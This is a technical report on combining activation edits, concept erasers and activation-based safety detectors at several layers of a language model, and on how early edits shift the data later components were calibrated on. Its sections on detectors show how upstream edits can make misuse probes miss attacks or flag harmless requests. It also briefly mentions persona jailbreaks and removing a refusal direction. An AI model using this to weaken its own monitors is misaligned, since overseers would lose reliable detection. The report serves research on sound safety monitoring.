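# How activation edits at several layers of a language model invalidate the data they were fitted on

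## Activation edits, detectors and the data they are fitted on

Activation editing changes how a large language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. The model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. An edit alters some of those numbers partway through, for example to make the output less toxic. An activation detector checks the numbers without changing them, looking for signs of a problem such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Developers build both tools from recordings of these numbers, usually taken from the unmodified model. If they then install several components at different depths, an edit at an early layer changes what the later layers receive, so the later components run on data unlike the data used to build them.

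### Layers, the residual stream and activations

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model first gives each token a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to a residual stream, a vector at each token position. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. The attention part of each layer also copies information from earlier tokens.

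A layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. Adding a vector to the stream has the same effect on later layers as adding the output of one more layer. The vector affects them directly, as part of the sum they take as input, and indirectly, by changing what the layers in between compute.

An activation is the vector a model holds at a given layer and token position while it processes a text. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) write a_ℓ(x) for the activation at layer ℓ when the original network processes input x. They write â_ℓ(x) for the activation at the same place after edits at earlier layers but before any edit at layer ℓ. Here a_ℓ(x) is a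 clean activation, and the edits at earlier layers are upstream edits.

### Steering vectors, erasers and detectors

A steering vector is a fixed vector that an edit adds to activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. The usual recipe is the difference of means. In the general form in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), the developer collects a set D₊ of examples that show the concept and a set D₋ of examples that do not, and computes

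v = (mean activation over D₊) − (mean activation over D₋).

During generation, the edit replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α is the strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common variants. Activation Addition uses a single pair of contrasting prompts, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages over many pairs, and Inference-Time Intervention works on individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

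The strength, like the vector, depends on the state of the model. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried each vector at two candidate layers and at whole-number strengths from 1 to 5. They kept the setting that brought out the trait most strongly while the text stayed coherent, then refined the strength in steps of 0.1. A strength chosen this way suits a model with no other edits. The residual stream also differs in size from layer to layer, so the same α can be a small change at one layer and a large one at another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore measures strength relative to the typical size of unsteered activations at the layer being edited. If an upstream edit changes that size, the same α produces a relatively larger or smaller change.

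An eraser removes from activations the information that a linear classifier could use to recover some concept, such as a person's gender. The standard example comes from *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation, which is the same as zero covariance between the activations and the class labels. The eraser that achieves this with the smallest average change is

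r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, the matrix W rescales the data to vary equally in all directions, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label. Fitting the eraser requires the mean and covariance matrix of recorded activations and their cross-covariance with the labels. The guarantee covers activations with those statistics, and only linear classifiers. Nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main eraser, tests against them as well.

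A detector is a classifier that reads activations and raises an alarm or switches an edit on. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight vector w, averages over the tokens of the prompt, adds a constant b and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training on labelled recordings sets w and b, which determine the direction and position of the decision boundary. The developer then picks a threshold τ and flags every prompt that scores above it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation data, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) simply sets a threshold that flags at most 5% of benign validation traces. At that threshold, the detector caught 93.1%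 of harmful chunks in new traces of AI agents at work.

A detector that is accurate on its calibration data (the recorded activations used to set its weights and threshold) may do very badly on other activations. The plain linear detector that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed about 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of attacks buried in very long ones. The model in that experiment had not been edited, however, and averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal in a way that an upstream edit may not.

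### Two ways of stacking edits

Developers who want several edits can put them all at one layer or spread them over successive layers. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) includes a single-layer baseline that multiplies the vector for each active behaviour by 3, sums the scaled vectors and adds the total at layer 10. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) calls the use of one merged vector "combined steering" and the injection of separate vectors at different places "simultaneous steering".

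When all the edits are at one layer, that layer still receives clean activations for any given text, so each vector is applied to the kind of data it was fitted on. Long outputs are a partial exception, because an edit changes which words the model writes, and the model then takes those words as input. The combined edits can still fail if the vectors point in overlapping directions or their sum is too large. Spreading the edits over successive layers keeps both of these hazards and adds the mismatch with the calibration data.

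A safety method from *The Assistant Axis* (2026) is one example. The axis is a direction in activation space that separates a model's normal assistant persona from other characters it can play. At each chosen layer, the edit measures how far the activation lies along the axis and raises any value below a floor to that floor. The floor is the 25th percentile of the values in a dataset of 912,000 samples. In Qwen 3 32B the edit runs at layers 46 to 53 of 64, and in Llama 3.3 70B at layers 56 to 71 of 80. Each edited layer after the first therefore receives activations that earlier layers may already have raised, but its floor was calculated from activations recorded without the edit.

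The method still cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to play a compliant character, by nearly 60% with no loss on four capability benchmarks. However, the researchers chose the range of layers and the percentile by testing whole stacks of edits, which would tend to exclude settings in which the edits interfere with one another.

### How an early edit can upset a later component

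Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a model with 32 layers. One team installs an edit at layer 10 that makes replies less toxic. Another team trains a detector of harmful requests on layer 20 activations recorded from the unmodified model, and sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of harmless requests. Each team tests its own component alone, and both pass.

With both installed, layers 11 to 20 compute from an edited stream, so the same request produces a different vector at the detector. The detector's scores may rise, so that it stops more innocent customers than intended, or fall, so that it lets harmful requests through. They may also hardly change, because a shift at right angles to the detector's weights has no effect on the score. The teams could not have predicted which would happen from their two separate tests. If the second team had installed another anti-toxicity edit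 at layer 20 instead of a detector, its strength would have been set for an unedited model, and it might overshoot on activations that the layer 10 edit had already shifted.

Such combinations are realistic, since *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* presents its detector as suited to use with steering that switches on in real time. Several research groups have noticed the resulting mismatch between clean and edited activations, though they disagree about its size. According to *LEACE*, any intervention at one layer changes the distribution of activations at later ones, so erasers fitted separately on the clean model "may fail to fully erase the target concept". Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), who propose *TOPOSTEER* as a method for choosing which layers to steer, observe that scores computed on the unsteered model may no longer describe it after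 the first injection. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues built a system in which a small detector at each layer decides how strongly to apply a toxicity edit there. The detectors are trained on clean activations and run on steered ones, but the group concludes that this has little practical effect.

Developers can fit edits at several layers independently, sequentially or jointly. Independent fitting uses clean activations for every layer's edit and installs all the edits together, ignoring how edits at lower layers change the activations at higher ones. Sequential fitting starts at the lowest edited layer, installs its edit, and makes new recordings to fit the next edit up, as in the "concept scrubbing" procedure in *LEACE*. Joint fitting optimises all the edits together against a single objective. Nguyen and colleagues also use the word "sequential" for a procedure that makes new recordings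 after each injection, but theirs picks layers in order of score. A later round can therefore edit a layer below one that already has a vector installed, making that vector out of date again.

### The measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 14 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a rise after an edit is a sign that the edit damaged fluency. Some papers leave out the exponential and report surprise in bits per byte of text.

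MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, used here as a rough check that an edit hasn't damaged the model's knowledge. The toxicity rate is the share of a model's completions that a separate classifier labels toxic or, in some studies, the classifier's average score. It needs to be read together with perplexity and MMLU, because an edit can always lower toxicity by damaging the model. In tests by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, the unmodified Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters had a toxicity rate of 25.5%, a perplexity of 13.65 on Wikipedia sentences and an MMLU score of 60.8%. Steering with CAA lowered toxicity to 13.7%, with a perplexity of 14.27 and an MMLU score of 60.0%.

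A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags at its chosen threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so it does not depend on a particular threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every harmful input scores higher than every harmless one.

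An upstream edit can raise a detector's false-positive rate without changing its AUROC. Suppose harmless inputs score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, with both sets of scores normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 then flags 5% of the harmless inputs and 91% of the harmful ones, and AUROC is about 0.98. If an edit raises every score by 1, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the detector flags 26% of harmless inputs. If the edit lowers every score by 1 instead, the detector flags only 64% of the harmful ones.

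*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar split in real detectors. Detectors trained on a base model kept much the same AUROC on two successors of that model, even though further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the detectors flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A study that reports only AUROC after an edit therefore omits how often the detector flags harmless requests, which its users would notice.

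Trait scores measure how strongly a text shows some quality, such as formality or sycophancy. A second language model, the judge, grades the output. Subbiah and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to grade both trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100, and required an average coherence of at least 75 when they tuned their vectors. Earlier researchers had found that this trait judge agreed well with people on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. There is less evidence that its grades for rhyme or podcast style are reliable.

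### What different kinds of evidence can show

A derivation can show how an early edit must affect a later fit under stated assumptions, such as that the layers in between act linearly. Real layers are not linear, so a derivation predicts the direction of the error more reliably than its size. Measurements on real models can show that an edit shifts activations at later layers, and by how much. The size of the shift alone does not determine whether it does harm, because a large shift may leave everything a later component depends on unchanged, while a small one may move many inputs across a threshold.

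Researchers can measure the harm from fitting later components on clean activations by fitting them again on activations recorded with the upstream edits running, then comparing the results with the model, layers, method and evaluation held fixed. Joint fitting gives a less clean comparison because it changes the objective as well as the data. Tests that install several steering vectors and find weaker traits or less coherent text are harder still to interpret, because overlapping directions and excessive total strength produce the same symptoms. Work on weight editing and model compression offers evidence by analogy, since changes to early layers also alter the data that later layers receive. However, those methods change the model's parameters permanently, and the sizes of their changes need not match those of activation edits.

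## Theory: what an early edit does to a later fit

An edit at one layer passes through all the layers after it, and may grow, shrink or change direction on the way. Its effect on a later component depends on its size and direction when it reaches that component's layer. For steering vectors, an equation from control theory can be used to calculate this layer by layer.

### The error equation

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat a model's layers as steps in time and each steering vector as a correction at one step. (They are not the group behind TOPOSTEER.) They start from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair has the wanted property and supplies the target activations. The other has the opposite property and supplies the source activations, which the edits should move onto the target. The average error then follows

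e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k).

- e(k) is the gap at layer k: the mean target activation minus the mean source activation, with any upstream edits running. It is a difference of means, and the aim is to bring it to zero.
- u(k) is the edit, the vector added to every source activation at layer k.
- A(k) is the layer's local gain, a matrix that gives the change in the layer's output for a small change in its input, averaged over the target prompts. In one dimension it is a single number. A gain of 1 passes a change on at full size, and a gain of 0.5 halves it.
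- w(k) is the disturbance, a contribution to the mean gap that arises because prompts differ from one another.

Before the layer, the source activation in pair i falls short of its target by e_i(k), and the edit makes up u(k) of that. The layer multiplies the remaining shortfall, e_i(k) − u(k), by its gain for that pair. Averaging over the pairs gives the mean gain times the mean remaining shortfall, plus a correction, w(k), because the gain and the shortfall vary together across pairs.

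For example, suppose two pairs have gaps of 0.6 and 1.4, and the layer's gains for them are 0.5 and 1.5. The mean gap and the mean gain are both 1, so their product is 1. But the gaps after the layer are 0.3 and 2.1, which average 1.2, and the extra 0.2 is the disturbance.

A gain of about 1 is a natural starting point, because each layer adds its result to the residual stream without removing its input. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models of 12 to 32 layers and found that as depth increased, the layers' gains moved closer to the identity matrix, which passes every change on unaltered. However, their largest model had only 2.3 billion parameters, and a layer whose overall gain is near 1 can still amplify or cancel particular directions.

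The equation also uses one average gain for all prompts. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measured how much gains differ between inputs. They computed 50 gain matrices at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and rated the similarity of the matrices' dominant directions from 0 to 1. For unrelated inputs, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. It was lower in the middle layers, where it was only about 0.5 even for related prompts. A single gain per layer is therefore a fair approximation in that model's early and late layers but a rough one in the middle layers.

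### Three clean vectors and an overshoot

Let e₀(k) be the clean gap, which a developer measures with no edits running. Let d(k) be the shift that upstream edits have caused in the source activations by the time they reach layer k. If the disturbance stays the same with and without the edits, subtracting one version of the error equation from the other gives

d(k+1) = A(k)[d(k) + u(k)], with d(1) = 0.

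Earlier edits have already moved the source mean at layer k toward the target by d(k), so the remaining gap is e₀(k) − d(k). An independently fitted edit still adds the full clean gap, e₀(k), so the source mean overshoots the target by d(k).

The table shows the results for gains of 1 and 0.5 in a one-dimensional example with three edited layers, a starting gap of 1 and a disturbance of 0.2 at each layer. A negative gap means the source mean has passed the target.

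| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1: clean gap, used as the edit | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Gain 1: gap on arrival, earlier edits running | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Gain 1: gap after the edit | 0 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Gain 0.5: clean gap, used as the edit | 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Gain 0.5: gap on arrival, earlier edits running | 1 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Gain 0.5: gap after the edit | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

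With a gain of 1, the three clean vectors add 1 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 3.6 by layer 3, where 1.4 would have been enough, so they overshoot by 2.2. The clean vector at layer 3 has the wrong sign, because the source mean is already 0.8 past the target when it arrives there. A correct edit would pull it back, but the clean vector pushes it another 1.4 forward.

Under sequential fitting, the first edit is still 1. It closes the gap at layer 1, so only the disturbance of 0.2 remains at layer 2, and the second edit is 0.2. The third edit is also 0.2, for the same reason. The edits add up to 1.4, and the source mean lands on the target at every layer. People usually apply a steering vector to all inputs, including those that need no correction. An input already at the target mean would move 1.4 past it with the sequential edits and 3.6 past it with the clean ones.

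With a gain of 0.5, the overshoot at layer 3 falls from 2.2 to 0.6, because each layer halves what it receives from the layer below. But the clean gap also shrinks, from 1.4 to 0.55, so the overshoot falls only from 157% to 109% of the correction layer 3 needed. Attenuation reduces this relative error only where later layers create much of the gap themselves. If the disturbance were zero, the clean gap at a later layer would be just the first layer's gap carried forward, and each upstream edit would be enough to close it by itself. Independently fitted vectors would then overshoot at layer k by k − 1 times the clean gap, whatever the gain.

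Lowering the strength of the edits can hide much of this overshoot. In the example with a gain of 1, multiplying all three clean vectors by about 0.39 brings their sum at layer 3 to the required 1.4, but the source mean then falls short at layers 1 and 2. An experiment that tunes one strength for the whole stack may therefore find little benefit from refitting, even if the unscaled vectors would overshoot badly. A single strength can't correct all the vectors if they point in different directions at different layers.

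### How far the one-dimensional picture holds

The example assumes that when the shift from an early edit reaches the later layer, it points the same way as the later vector. Some evidence supports this for difference-of-means vectors. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues cite an earlier observation that the clean gaps at different layers always have positive cosine similarity, meaning that they point in broadly the same direction. Vectors fitted in other ways may behave differently. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which studied vectors trained to improve reasoning, concludes that steering at an earlier layer does not simply reproduce the steering directions of later layers. If the shift is at right angles to the later vector, that vector does not repeat a correction already made, but the activations still differ from those used for fitting.

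The disturbance w(k) also depends on the edits more than the example assumes, because an upstream edit can change how much the gaps differ between pairs. Suppose the two earlier pairs, with gains of 0.5 and 1.5, have the same gains at the next layer. Without an edit, their gaps of 0.3 and 2.1 produce a disturbance of 0.45 there. An edit of 1 at the first layer changes the arriving gaps to −0.2 and 0.6, and the disturbance drops to 0.2. The proof, however, treats w(k) as coming from outside the system.

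Larger edits can make the linear approximation even less accurate. In the error bound of Skifstad and colleagues, the part that comes from treating a layer as linear grows with the square of the distance from the reference activations. Steering may move activations a long way in practice. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, examined two settings selected for strong steering effects, one in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. They measured the natural change in activations between prompts with scrambled worked examples and prompts with correct ones. The effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and vectors of natural size did little.

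If, as that result suggests, a vector has to go far beyond the mean activation of good examples before the model's behaviour changes, then overshooting that target is not harmful in itself. *MoRFI* (2026) also found overshooting, in edits that helped fine-tuned models recover knowledge. At the middle layer where they were applied, the best-performing edits were on average between 1.93 and 4.09 times as large as the displacement that fine-tuning had caused, and recovery did not seem to suffer. *MoRFI* describes this as consistent with self-repair, in which later layers partly undo a change, but leaves a direct measurement of the overshoot to future work. Both studies edited a single layer, and neither tested whether a second edit at a later layer would still work as intended.

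### Why refitted edits leave a steady error

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues use their equation to ask what happens when each edit is proportional to the gap that remains, u(k) = αe(k). Control engineers call this proportional control. Substituting it into the error equation gives

e(k+1) = (1 − α)A(k)e(k) + w(k).

Suppose that no layer can enlarge a change by more than a factor of M. Each layer then multiplies the leftover gap by at most q = M|1 − α|. This factor is less than 1 when the strength α is between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M, which is a range of 0 to 2 if M is 1 and 0.5 to 1.5 if M is 2. Within this range, the initial gap shrinks toward zero, and the rest of the gap never exceeds the largest disturbance divided by 1 − q.

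The gap does not fade to zero, however, because every layer adds a new disturbance. If the gains and disturbances settle down to constant values A and w as depth increases, the gap on arrival settles at

e_ss = (I − (1 − α)A)⁻¹w,

where I is the identity matrix. At a strength of 1 this is simply w, which is why the second and third refitted edits in the example were both 0.2. Each edit closes the gap at its own layer, and the next layer opens it again. At a strength of 0.5, with a gain of 1, the gap on arrival would settle at 0.4. Each edit would then close half of it. To remove the steady error, the group adds terms that respond to accumulated past gaps and to changes in the gap, which gives the method its name, PID (proportional-integral-derivative) Steering.

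The proof requires that gains and disturbances be bounded, that the layers be close to linear, and that the strength be the same in every direction. The exact formula for e_ss also requires gains and disturbances to converge with depth, and there is no particular reason to expect that across the few dozen different layers of a real model. The bound is safer because it does not require convergence.

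The proof also assumes that each edit is proportional to the gap measured with earlier edits running, and this assumption matters more for stacked edits. The paper classes Activation Addition as proportional control, along with sequential methods, but Activation Addition uses clean vectors, which come from the unedited model. These vectors are proportional to the gap in a model without edits, so the stability guarantee does not cover them. For example, with a gain of 1 and a disturbance of 0.2, a strength of 1 is ideal for refitted edits. With clean vectors at the same strength, the gap just before the edit at five successive layers is 1, 0.2, −0.8, −2.0 and −3.4, and it keeps growing in size. With a gain of 0.5, the gap stays bounded, and the overshoot after each edit eventually settles at 0.4.

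Sequential fitting uses feedback only while the developer is calculating the vectors. The finished vectors are fixed and do not respond to the input. Skifstad and colleagues criticize PID Steering for this, describing its precomputed signals as "effectively yielding an open-loop solution". Their own controller uses feedback during generation. It measures the activation at each layer and adds more or less depending on how far a chosen feature is from its target value. It can therefore adjust to an unusual prompt, where a vector refitted for the average prompt can still overshoot.

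### Detectors: lost calibration and lost discrimination

A detector reads activations without changing them, so it can't overshoot, but an upstream edit can change its score. If the detector has weight vector g and a shift d arrives at its layer, the score before any conversion to a 0-to-1 scale changes by g·d, which is the component of d along g multiplied by the length of g. When the layers between the edit and the detector have the same gain for every input, a fixed steering vector changes every score by the same amount.

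The threshold stays fixed when an upstream edit shifts the detector's scores. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as a percentile of the scores on harmless calibration prompts, the 95th for a false-alarm budget of 5%. The paper distinguishes ranking failures, in which harmful inputs don't score higher than harmless ones, from operating-point failures, in which the ranking is good but the threshold is in the wrong place for catching attacks. Upstream edits can cause either kind. The detector has lost discrimination if its scores separate the classes less well than before, and only calibration if all it needs is a new threshold.

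The table uses the same detector as before, with a threshold of 1.645. Its harmless scores average 0 and its harmful scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how many attacks the detector catches after a developer resets the threshold to restore a 5% false alarm rate.

| Change caused by the upstream edit | False alarms, old threshold | Attacks caught, old threshold | AUROC | Attacks caught, new threshold |
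|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 91% | 0.98 | 91% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.4% | 64% | 0.98 | 91% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 26% | 99% | 0.98 | 91% |
| Scores move at random, standard deviation 2 | 23% | 73% | 0.83 | 38% |
| Harmless scores rise by 1, harmful scores fall by 1 | 26% | 64% | 0.76 | 26% |

When all scores fall by 1, the detector misses 36% of attacks instead of 9%. False alarms almost vanish, so a team that monitors only complaints from ordinary users would think the detector had improved. Lowering the threshold by 1 fully restores the detector's original accuracy.

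Changing the threshold cannot fix the cases in the last two rows, where random movement spreads both groups of scores until they overlap, or opposite movements bring the groups together. Even a fixed steering vector can have similar effects when its gain depends on the input, because different inputs then shift by different amounts. An edit that switches on only for suspicious inputs is likely to move harmful and harmless scores by different amounts, since it is meant to treat them differently. Retraining the detector's weights on edited activations may still help if the information survives in some other direction, but not if the edit has removed it.

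Real changes in data can fall between these cases. Tehabsim and colleagues set detection thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on curated instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless real-user prompts, depending on the model. A linear detector on the Vicuna model flagged 16.4% of them and caught 76.5% of attacks on average across twelve types. Resetting its threshold on real-user prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the catch rate fell to 40.3%. The harmless scores had moved while the attacks stayed the same, so part of the apparent detection power had come from using harmless prompts that were unrealistically easy to tell from attacks. New prompts caused this shift, and an upstream edit might move scores differently.

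In the same experiments, MTK on Llama-2 caught 11.4% of one type of attack at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at a rate of 7.6%. The attack scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold, and AUROC for that type was 0.942 in both cases. When scores are bunched like this, an upstream edit far weaker than the one in the worked example could switch detection of the attack on or off.

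### Why an eraser's guarantee depends on its data

A linear eraser multiplies an activation x by a matrix Q and adds a constant. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can recover the concept after this edit if and only if Q sends every column of the cross-covariance matrix between activations and labels to zero. With two classes, every column lies along the difference between the class means, so Q has to remove that direction. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an eraser fitted to one set of activations will satisfy the condition on another.

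Suppose the two class means at some layer of the clean model differ by (1, 0), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The eraser fitted to this data removes the first coordinate and leaves the second. An upstream edit then affects the classes unequally, so their means differ by (1, 0.5). The eraser still removes only the first coordinate, so a linear classifier can use the remaining difference of 0.5 in the second to predict the class better than a constant guess.

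Some upstream edits leave the guarantee intact. Adding the same vector to every activation at the eraser's layer changes the mean but not the covariances, so the condition still holds. The eraser's constant term was chosen for the old mean, so it now adds the same unnecessary offset to every activation. This offset carries no information about the label, but it means the eraser's edit is no longer the smallest one that works.

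Even after an early eraser removes a concept completely, in the linear sense, the concept can reappear in later layers. This could not happen if those layers applied the same linear map to each activation separately, and later erasers would then be unnecessary. But real layers are nonlinear and can turn information that only a nonlinear classifier could read into a form that a linear one can. Attention can also bring in information about the concept from other tokens. In either case, the concept may reappear in a different direction from the one it had in the clean model. An eraser fitted on clean activations would then miss it, but one fitted sequentially would not.

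### When stacking does no harm

Clean-fitted components can work together under conditions that follow from these derivations. Any one of the following may be enough for a particular component.

- The arriving shift is at right angles to whatever the later component reads. For a detector, this means g·d = 0. For a steering vector, it means that the upstream edit has not already closed part of the gap that the vector should close. Developers need to check the shift on arrival, since the layers in between may have turned it.
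- The layers in between cancel most of the shift. A low gain in the relevant direction is enough, even if the shift survives in others.
- The later component has room to spare. If harmful scores averaged 8 instead of 3 and the threshold were 4, a shift of 1 in either direction would leave both false alarms and missed attacks below 0.2%.
- The later edit measures the current activation and adds only what is missing. In the three-layer example, such an edit would find a gap of 0.2 at layer 2 and add 0.2, without refitting. The floor in *The Assistant Axis* works in this way, although it comes from clean activations and may be out of date.
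- The upstream edit moves every activation by the same amount. This protects an eraser's guarantee and a detector's ranking, but not the detector's threshold or the strength of a later steering vector.
- The developer set the later strength or threshold with the whole stack running. This corrects one number per component and leaves its direction as it was.

An early edit can disturb a later fit even when their directions are nearly orthogonal. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the width of one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.017 in absolute value. But the longer vector measured by Shih and colleagues was 77 times as long as a natural change, so it would still move activations along a random direction by about 1.3 times the length of that change. The directions of safety components are also not random relative to one another.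 A vector that suppresses toxic replies and a detector of harmful requests probably depend on related features, so their directions are more likely to overlap than those of a formality vector and a cyberattack detector.

To check the size and direction of the shift that reaches the later component, a developer has to record activations from the model with its upstream edits running. Refitting the component requires the same recordings, so for a difference-of-means vector or a threshold, refitting takes little more work than the check.

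## Measurements of how an edit travels through later layers

Researchers measure an edit's effect on a later layer by running the same text with and without the edit and subtracting one activation from the other at that layer. The difference is the shift d(k) from the error equation, measured directly instead of calculated from each layer's gain. Most of these studies edit only one layer.

### Shifts spread out and turn

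The most detailed measurements come from *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, which used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to math problems. Each run trained a vector at only one layer. They then recorded the shift each vector caused at every later layer, token by token.

Every token receives the same shift at the layer where the vector is added. To test how long the shifts stay uniform, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each token's shift and the average shift. For the vector at Qwen's lowest layer, the similarity was 0.96 one layer later, 0.52 at layer 10 and 0.31 at layer 25, before it rose to 0.57 at the last layer. In Llama it fell faster, to 0.24 by layer 11, and then also rose to 0.57. A detector in the middle of either model would therefore receive a different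 shift for each input, and a new threshold might not be enough to restore its accuracy.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also compares each shift arriving at a later layer with the vector trained there. In Qwen, the shift from the layer 10 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the vector for layer 11, 0.21 with the one for layer 15 and 0.09 with the one for layer 19. The paper describes the shifts as nearly orthogonal to later vectors, which is accurate for distant layers, but between neighbouring layers in Qwen the similarity ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

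Two orthogonal vectors can sometimes produce the same behaviour. To test for this, the researchers trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 and forced them to be orthogonal to the originals. Neither matched the originals' accuracy, which suggests that the direction at each layer matters and that vectors at different layers work by different mechanisms.

These results weaken the one-dimensional account of overshoot, in which an arriving shift points the same way as the later vector. If the two have equal length and a cosine similarity of c, the shift's component along the later vector is only c times that vector's length. The overshoot is then about half the later vector's length at a similarity of 0.51, and less than a tenth at 0.09. Developers who space their edits widely should see less overshoot. However, overshoot also depends on the shift's length. A shift five times as long as the later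 vector would overshoot by 45% of that vector's length even at a similarity of 0.09.

Difference-of-means vectors may overlap more than these trained vectors because, as noted earlier, the gaps between means in the unedited model point in broadly the same direction at different layers. But the shift caused by an edit can change direction as it passes through later layers.

Overshoot could also reappear at the output. At Qwen's final layer, the average shifts from vectors at different layers had pairwise similarities of at least 0.75, except those involving the last layer's own vector, which were about 0.21. Two vectors that are nearly orthogonal at the layer where they meet may therefore push the output in the same direction, and together push it too far. The researchers measured one vector at a time, so they did not test the combined effect.

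### Activations that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, ask whether any prompt could make an unedited model produce a steered activation. Let r̃ᵢ be the steered activation at token i of one prompt, and r′ₖ the clean activation at token k of a different prompt, both at the same layer. For a difference-of-means vector computed from at least two examples of each kind, they prove that

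P(r̃ᵢ = r′ₖ) = 0.

There are only countably many prompts, so with probability 1 over the model's random initial parameters, no prompt reproduces the steered activation.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. The group rules out the first case by constructing parameters for which the distance is not zero. The argument requires real-analytic activation functions in the feedforward parts of the model, which include GELU but not ReLU. It also requires initial parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, a finite number of gradient descent steps, and exact arithmetic. A further theorem shows that if a vector is deliberately chosen to match another prompt's activation,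 the match almost surely breaks at the next token.

None of this implies that steered activations harm later layers. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it applies even to a steering vector one billionth of the usual length, which would have no noticeable effect on later layers. Almost every point in activation space is unreachable in this sense, including points arbitrarily close to natural activations. Every new prompt also produces activations that were absent from the data used to calibrate detectors and steering vectors. The effect on these tools depends on how far the activations have moved and in which direction, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

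Their experiments give some idea of the distances in three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers either removed a direction that controls refusal or added an "evil" persona vector, with ten prompts for each. A search algorithm then tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find a prompt that produced the recorded activations. It recovered the original prompts from clean activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers instead chose the token with the nearest activations at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. The steered activations were far from those of every candidate, but usually closest to those of their original prompt.

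The search covered only prompts of the original length, so the group also tried longer ones, placing up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered activations than they were with no examples. Prompting a model into the steered behaviour therefore looks like a poor way to collect calibration data for a later component.

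### Validity decay

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a graded version of the same idea. They assume that when a model handles a text well, its activations at a given layer lie near some low-dimensional surface, or manifold. They also assume that an activation's validity, a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably the remaining layers can turn it into output, falls with distance from the manifold. If steering changes an activation h to h + mΔh, average validity therefore declines as the strength m moves away from zero, which they call validity decay.

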